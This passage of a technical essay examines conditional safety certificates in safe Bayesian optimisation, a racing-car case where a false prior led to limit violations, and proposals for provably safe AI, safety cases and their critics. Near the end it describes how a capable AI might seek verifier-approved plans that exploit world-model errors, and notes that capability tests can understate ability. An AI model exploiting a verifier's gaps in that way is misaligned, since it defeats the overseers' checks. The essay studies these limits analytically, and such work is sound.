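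1. It draws random coefficients and a random noise value for each measurement so far.
2. It subtracts the noise values from the measurements, then changes the coefficients as little as possible so that the candidate passes through the corrected values.
3. It repeats this many times and takes the lowest and highest candidate value at each setting. These values form an uncertainty tube.
4. It certifies every setting where the bottom of the tube is at least h, and picks the next trial much as SafeOpt does.

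As with the norm estimates, scenario theory determines how many candidates are enough. If f comes from the same distribution as the candidates, it leaves the tube only if at some point it is above all of them or below all of them, and this becomes unlikely as the number of candidates grows.

In an example with 1,000 settings, the user wants f to leave the tube with probability at most ν = 0.1, at confidence 0.999. The classical theorem requires 21,338 candidates because it allows for a different candidate determining each of the tube's 2,000 upper and lower values. Only 41 candidates actually shaped the tube. A newer theorem lets the user count these candidates, called support scenarios, afterwards. With this theorem, 674 candidates were enough, and 28 of them shaped the tube. The algorithm drew 1,877 candidates in total, including those from earlier attempts, and the final tube was narrower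 than the classical one over most of the range.

### What the sampling model assumes about f

The method assumes that the user can draw independent samples from the noise distribution, which may have heavy tails. It also assumes that f is random and, given the data so far, has the same distribution as the candidates.

The second assumption, which replaces the norm bound, is strong. The paper notes that the candidates' distribution generally differs from the Bayesian posterior, which combines the prior and the data by Bayes' rule. Suppose f at one setting has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and a trial returns 3. The candidates at that setting have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so 0.13 per cent of them are negative. The posterior has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.71, so the probability of a negative value is 1.7 per cent.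 A user who believes the prior and the noise model therefore cannot believe the second assumption in this case. The two distributions nearly agree when there is very little noise and the coefficients are independent Gaussians of equal variance.

The model can include jumps, which a finite Lipschitz constant rules out. Tokmak and colleagues built one from step-shaped blocks, called Haar wavelets, with heavy-tailed coefficients, and the tube contained their discontinuous test function. But the user has to build the jumps into the model. In the example with 1,000 settings, the blocks are waves with periods of at least 0.4 on a range of length 1, so the candidates are very unlikely to contain a resonance dip 0.02 wide. If a machine has such a dip next to its seed and the tube certifies that region, the first trial there can fail in nearly every run. As with the bounds for GP draws, the stated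 probability is an average over functions.

### From one trial to a whole run

Both methods still need a safe seed. The table shows how each one changes SafeOpt's premises and guarantee.

| Method | Premises removed | Premises added | New guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, without noise | Kernel, B and L | The algorithm learns after each trial whether it was safe, and T is fixed in advance | At most αT unsafe trials, with certainty |
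| Conformal, with noise | Kernel, B, L and R | Independent noise with a known tail limit, and T fixed in advance | At most αT unsafe trials, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Function-based | Kernel, B, L and R | The user can sample the noise, and f has the candidates' distribution given the data | Each trial is safe with probability at least 1 − ν, at confidence 1 − κ |

The function-based theorem covers each trial separately and does not guarantee safety over a whole run. With ν = 0.1 and 20 trials, the failure probabilities can add up to 2, so the union bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee safety with 95 per cent probability over 20 trials using that bound, the user would need ν = 0.0025 and roughly 40 times as many candidates, which would also widen the tube. The paper claims only a per-trial result, whereas *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* claims that its scenario-based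 norm estimate holds jointly for all trials.

A trial picked at random from a finished noise-free run was unsafe with probability at most α, but the violation rate does not bound the risk of any particular trial. For example, the first trial may be unsafe in every run.

Tokmak and colleagues tested their algorithm for 30 trials on a synthetic function, and it found the maximum without a violation. They then used it to tune two gains of a Furuta pendulum, choosing from 10,201 pairs. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. With ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, none of the 20 trials was unsafe, although the guarantee allows an average of two unsafe trials in such a run. The pendulum also swung much less with the tuned gains than with the initial ones. However, the pendulum experiment was a single run, and the team left the effect of a wrong model to future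 work.

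## What a conditional certificate is worth, and the lesson for provably safe AI

Because a certificate is conditional, anyone deciding whether to run a machine has to add their own doubt about the premises to δ.

### How doubt about a premise adds to δ

Let q be the user's probability that at least one premise is false, and let r be the probability of an unsafe trial in that case. The total risk is then at most

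(1 − q)·δ + q·r ≤ δ + q.

The proof puts no limit on r, so a cautious user has to take r = 1. With δ = 0.01 and a 10 per cent chance that the norm of f exceeds B, the bound on the risk is 11 per cent. Cutting δ to one in a million only lowers the bound to about 10 per cent.

In the example of 20 well-separated trials, the smaller δ raises β only from 20.1 to 21.0. Doubling B to 20 raises β to 30.1, but it may improve safety far more. If the user puts the chance that the norm exceeds 20 at only 2 per cent, the bound falls from 11 to 3 per cent. However, the band is then 50 per cent wider, which may leave the algorithm unable to certify anything.

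The chance q that at least one premise is wrong is the sum of the separate chances of error, less any overlap. Suppose the user puts the chance of error at 10 per cent for B, 5 per cent for L, 2 per cent for the noise constant and 1 per cent for the seed. Then q is at least 10 per cent and at most 18 per cent, reaching 18 only if the errors never coincide. The kernel needs no separate figure, because a function outside the RKHS has an infinite norm and so exceeds B.

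The actual risk may be much lower than δ + q, since a false premise often does no harm. In the simulations with B at a quarter of the true norm, 13 per cent of runs on the worst function included an unsafe trial. With r = 0.13, q = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the total risk is about 2 per cent. But that value of r comes from 100 artificial functions, and no theorem shows that it holds for a particular machine.

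The 10 per cent figure is hard to improve with experience. Weather forecasters get better because they find out the next day whether it rained, but SafeOpt users never find out the true norm. A safe run doesn't show that B was high enough, and an unsafe trial might be due to noise.

False premises can also affect many machines at once. Suppose a company tunes 100 robots of one design, each in its own run with δ = 0.01. If the premises hold, at most one run on average should include an unsafe trial. If B is too low for the design, all 100 runs may include unsafe trials for the same reason.

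### Which premises a user can check

The table sorts the premises by where their values can come from, what data could refute them and what the user can monitor during a run. It includes two of the theorem's implicit premises, that f does not change during the run and that f measures the harm the user cares about.

| Premise | Source other than belief | Data that would refute it | Check during the run |
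|---|---|---|---|
| Safe seed | Earlier operation at that setting | Repeated trials that average clearly below h | Repeat the seed |
| Noise limit E | Sensor specifications or the range of the score | Two results at one setting more than 2E apart | Repeat old settings |
| Lipschitz constant L | Sometimes physics, as with a braking car | Two results that differ by more than L·d + 2E | Compare each result with all earlier ones |
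| Norm bound B for a given kernel | Rarely available | Data that no function of norm B or less can explain | Recompute the smallest norm that fits |
| Kernel k without a norm bound | Known smoothness, in some cases | None | None |
| f does not change | Controlled conditions | An old setting that now gives a clearly different result | Return to the seed at intervals |
| f ≥ h means no harm | Knowledge of how the machine fails | An accident at a setting with f ≥ h | Independent sensors or a human observer |

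The kernel premise is the hardest to test. For the usual kernels, some function in the RKHS passes through any finite list of values at separate settings, so no data can show that f lies outside the RKHS. The premise can be tested only together with a number for B. Fiedler and colleagues call the assumption that f is in the RKHS harmless in most cases, which is easier to accept for Matérn kernels than for the squared exponential kernel.

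Most of the tests involve two premises at once. If the seed returns 1.5 in the morning and 1.2 in the afternoon, and E = 0.1, then either the noise limit is wrong or the machine has changed. The user should stop in either case, but needs to know which it was before restarting. Change is common in practice. Stenger and colleagues describe tuning methods for controllers whose best settings shift as the actuators wear.

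A check during the run helps only if it reveals the false premise at a setting that is still safe. Suppose L = 3, E = 0.1 and h = 0, and a trial at x = 0.5 returns 1.0. The Lipschitz rule then certifies x = 0.7. If the trial there returns 0.1, the two results differ by 0.9, which is more than the permitted 0.8, so L or E is wrong. If E is valid, f(0.7) is at least zero, so the machine was not in danger. If the trial had instead returned −0.5, the user would have discovered the error only through an accident. Near a stability boundary, where performance looks flat until it collapses, discovery through an accident is the more likely outcome.

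The user can directly confirm only the seed, by running it many times. Passing every check on B and L shows only that the data so far are consistent with the assumed values, and the user still has to believe that any further data would be too.

### A false premise on a racetrack

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers in which Bayesian optimisation tuned a controller or robot on real hardware. In 57 of them, the researchers used the basic method with no extensions. Safe exploration was among the most popular extensions, but the review found that researchers used advanced methods mostly on laboratory demonstrators.

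These counts do not give a failure rate. Researchers may be less likely to publish a run that wrecked the equipment, and most of the papers did not test a safety certificate. Even 110 independent runs with no unsafe trial would only rule out failure rates above 2.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The review does point to safety violations in one hardware study, the 2019 paper by Wischnewski and colleagues. They used SafeOpt to tune the DevBot 2.0, a full-size autonomous racing car, by adjusting a single scale factor for the accelerations that the car's planning software could request. A higher factor meant a faster lap. After each lap, the algorithm received the largest values of three safety measures: the distance from the planned line, the wheel slip, and the difference in slip angle between the front and rear axles. Wheel slip had to stay below 10 per cent.

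The team knew that the theory required a bound on the RKHS norm, which is usually unknown in practice. They tried to be careful in other ways, with a rough Matérn kernel and a short length scale. They also gave the GP a nonzero prior mean. From manual driving, they judged that scale factors below 1.0 were not critical, so for each safety measure they chose an exponential curve that reached its limit at exactly 1.0.

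On the track, the car exceeded the wheel-slip limit on some laps. The original paper attributes this to a mismatch between the prior mean and the real car, not to the GP hyperparameters in general, as the review does.

The published settings show how large the mismatch was. The algorithm settled on a scale factor of 0.83 because wheel slip prevented it from going higher. At that factor, the prior mean for wheel slip was 3.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so the limit was six standard deviations above the mean. When the prior mean is not zero, the norm bound applies to the difference between f and that mean. A function that reaches the limit at 0.83 therefore has a norm of at least 6, so a valid β must also be at least 6. The review lists this experiment among those with β = 2, while the original paper plots bands of three standard deviations.

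With either multiplier, the model certified much of the dangerous range as safe before the car had driven a lap. A three-standard-deviation band around the priors already satisfies all three limits for every scale factor up to about 0.90. The prior mean in effect supplied a large seed set of scale factors assumed to be safe, some of which were unsafe.

The car did not crash, nobody was hurt, and the car was probably never close to a spin. Neither the safety driver nor the data indicated that the car was unstable, and the team concluded that the 10 per cent limit was too strict. The experiment is evidence that an algorithm can break its stated constraint because of a false premise.

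Many teams now keep the hyperparameters fixed during a run, which Stenger and colleagues present as a response to such problems. Fixing them prevents a bad refit, but Wischnewski and colleagues had also fixed theirs. The review acknowledges that it is not always clear how to choose these values for a truly unknown function.

### The case for the certificates and the case against

The strongest argument for a conditional certificate is that its premises can be examined separately. When a run goes wrong, the proof gives a short list of possible causes, and the racing team could identify the cause of its failure. The proof also shows which premises an algorithm could do without, as LoSBO does without B.

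Testing alone cannot support claims of very small failure probabilities either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of runs are unsafe, an engineer needs 299 runs without a failure. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million. A proof can establish limits this low without those runs, but only for the part of the risk that comes from noise.

Even without a valid certificate, the algorithms are safer than random search. In the simulations of SafeOpt with β = 2, about 4 per cent of runs included an unsafe trial. If a fifth of the settings were unsafe, 20 random trials would include an unsafe one in 99 per cent of runs. But random search is a weak baseline, because the alternative is usually an experienced engineer who changes the settings in small steps. On the racing car, manual tuning had reached a scale factor of 0.9, compared with the algorithm's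 0.83. Without data on how often careful engineers break the same limits, we can't tell which approach is safer.

The main argument against the certificates is that they invite more confidence than they justify. In the racing paper, for example, conditions varied from lap to lap, so the team tightened the safety limits and proved that this covered the variation with the required probability. The proof assumed that SafeOpt kept within the tightened limits with that probability. With a hand-picked β and a wrong prior mean, SafeOpt had no such guarantee, so the new theorem relied on a false premise.

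Fiedler and colleagues' objection to relying on B is fair, but it does not apply equally to certificates based on a braking limit or a sensor's range. Whether a certificate deserves trust depends mostly on its least checkable premise, and δ carries no information about that premise.

### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Some researchers want similar guarantees for advanced AI. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro published *Provably safe systems*, which argues that people can control highly capable AI only by building systems that provably meet human-specified requirements. They expect AI to do much of the work of finding the proofs. A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check, so people would not have to trust the system that found it.

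In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a neural network that learns to add numbers. An automated tool analyzes the network and writes a Python program that does the same thing. The researchers then prove, in the verification language Dafny, that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example but takes it as a sign that the wider goal is not impossible. He also proposes outlawing artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

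*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper argues that above certain levels of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety with evidence that justifies high confidence, and it compares this requirement with the standards for critical infrastructure.

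The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million behind *Safeguarded AI*, a programme with the same aim. As ARIA originally described it, researchers would combine scientific world models with proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents. The goal was quantitative guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. One group of projects would build languages and tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would use frontier AI to help experts model complex real-world systems, and a third would apply the results.

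The programme has since changed course. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part because it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default. It decided to expand the work on languages and tools instead. In 2026, leadership passed from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, to Nora Ammann, and ARIA announced that the applications would focus mainly on cybersecurity. The original plan, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, was to demonstrate that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields. By August 2026, ARIA was inviting proposals under an open call and expected to fund only a few.

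The new focus on cybersecurity makes the world model easier to supply, because much of what a proof has to describe is software, which people wrote and can read. A model of a power grid or a hospital has to include equipment, weather and people.

### The critics and the replies

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique from August 2024, centres on that difficulty. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to work from. Even with such rules, he adds, it would be very hard to get models and data about the starting conditions that are accurate enough to derive strong guarantees. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed them.

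In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expects the next decade to bring much more powerful adversaries, which will make strong guarantees more necessary, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics, which will make proofs easier to produce.

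Greater mathematical ability answers only part of Dickson's objection. It should make proofs easier to produce, and it may help scientists build better models, but it does not provide the missing measurements. Even a brilliant mathematician cannot determine the norm of f from 20 noisy trials. Likewise, an AI system that has to predict how a new molecule will affect the human body may need experiments rather than proofs.

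The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the point about biology more bluntly, saying that one proposal calls for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker supports using AI to write formally verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues argue instead that systems with guarantees could plausibly remain competitive.

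SafeOpt gives a reason to take the worry about competitiveness seriously. A user can make the certificate's assumptions more likely to hold by choosing a large norm bound B, but the algorithm may then be unable to leave its seed set. Similarly, a world model that allows for more possible behaviours is more likely to include the true one, but the verifier can approve fewer actions. Whether any model can be broad enough to include the truth and still let the verifier approve useful actions will depend on the task.

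### Where the comparison holds

In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model corresponds to SafeOpt's kernel, norm bound and noise constant. The proof relies on these claims about the world but cannot establish them. The safety specification corresponds to the choice of f and h, and it can fail in the same way. For example, the quadrotor crashed when safety was defined by tracking error alone.

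The same risk arithmetic applies to provably safe AI. Suppose a verifier has a one in a billion chance of error, and the developer sees a 5 per cent chance that the world model leaves out something important and a 5 per cent chance that the specification does. The developer can then bound the total risk only at about 10 per cent, and a better verifier would barely lower that bound.

For medicines, which Tegmark uses as a comparison, the numbers come from a different source. Regulators rely largely on trials with a sample of patients and do not require a complete model of the human body. The trial figures are valid as long as future patients resemble the sample. This is also an assumption, but doctors can monitor it after the drug goes on sale.

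### Where the comparison breaks down

A proof about a program can be more exact than a proof about a quadrotor, because a verifier has access to the whole program and can cover every input. SafeOpt has to infer f from a few measurements, which may miss a narrow dip between them. For Tegmark's addition program, the remaining doubts are about the proof checker, the compiler, the hardware and whether "adds correctly" is what the user wanted. The first three are the same for every program, so engineers can study them once and reuse the result.

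This exactness has limits. The proof applies to the Python program, so the user has to run that program instead of the neural network or prove that the two always agree. Larger designs are also harder to prove correct. Hardware designers have proved that a circuit divides double-precision numbers correctly, but this took 7.5 hours of computation even after they had split the problem into parts, and they still rely on randomised tests for larger designs. If a specification refers to events outside the computer, such as injuries, the proof again needs a world model.

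An AI system may also change the world that the model describes. SafeOpt assumes a fixed f, and trying one pair of gains on a quadrotor does not change how the quadrotor would fly with another pair. But if an AI system advises millions of investors, its advice can move the market it was built to predict. A world model based on data from before the system's release could be accurate on the first day and wrong a month later because of the system's own actions.

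Adversaries make this worse because, unlike sensor noise, an attacker will search for situations that the world model omits. A capable AI system might do the same without hostile intent. If it searches for the highest-scoring plan that the verifier approves, the search will favor harmful plans that an error in the model makes look both safe and rewarding. SafeOpt's tendency to pick settings that wrongly look safe is a mild version of this problem. An AI system that can consider far more plans has more chances to find such an error.

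### How a safety case records assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Developers of nuclear plants and railways have long written safety cases, and AI researchers have adapted the idea. A proof can be one piece of evidence in such a case, alongside test results and operating records.

A common format, Goal Structuring Notation, presents the argument as a diagram in which each claim is supported by narrower claims and finally by evidence. Each assumption appears in an oval marked with an A, attached to the step that relies on it, so a reviewer can see which conclusions lose their support if an assumption such as the norm bound is wrong. However, the notation does not require anyone to justify the assumption, and writing "‖f‖ₖ ≤ 10" in an oval makes the system no safer than stating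 it in a theorem.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) re-examines the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It cites both the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues and a template for a "cyber inability" argument. In such an argument, the developer claims that a model cannot help enough with cyberattacks to pose an unacceptable risk, and supports this with the model's failure on a set of test tasks rather than with a theorem. The conclusion depends on assuming that the tasks represent real attacks and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. A test score, like the steepest slope between measured settings, is only a lower bound, because better prompts or tools may reveal more ability.

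The same paper cites Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, who proposed dynamic safety cases, in which engineers link assumptions to data from the running system and revise the argument when the data contradict them. For the racing car, the team could have written an entry that listed the prior mean for wheel slip, cited manual driving as its basis, and required them to stop if a lap fell outside the predicted band.

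Such a rule would still have required judgement. The car showed high wheel slip on a lap at a scale factor of 0.5, where the prior mean was only 0.6 per cent. The team plausibly attributed the reading to the car's standing start, and the algorithm continued to explore because the other scale factors were safe under the prior. With a written stopping rule, the team would have had to examine that explanation before the next lap and decide for themselves whether it was right.
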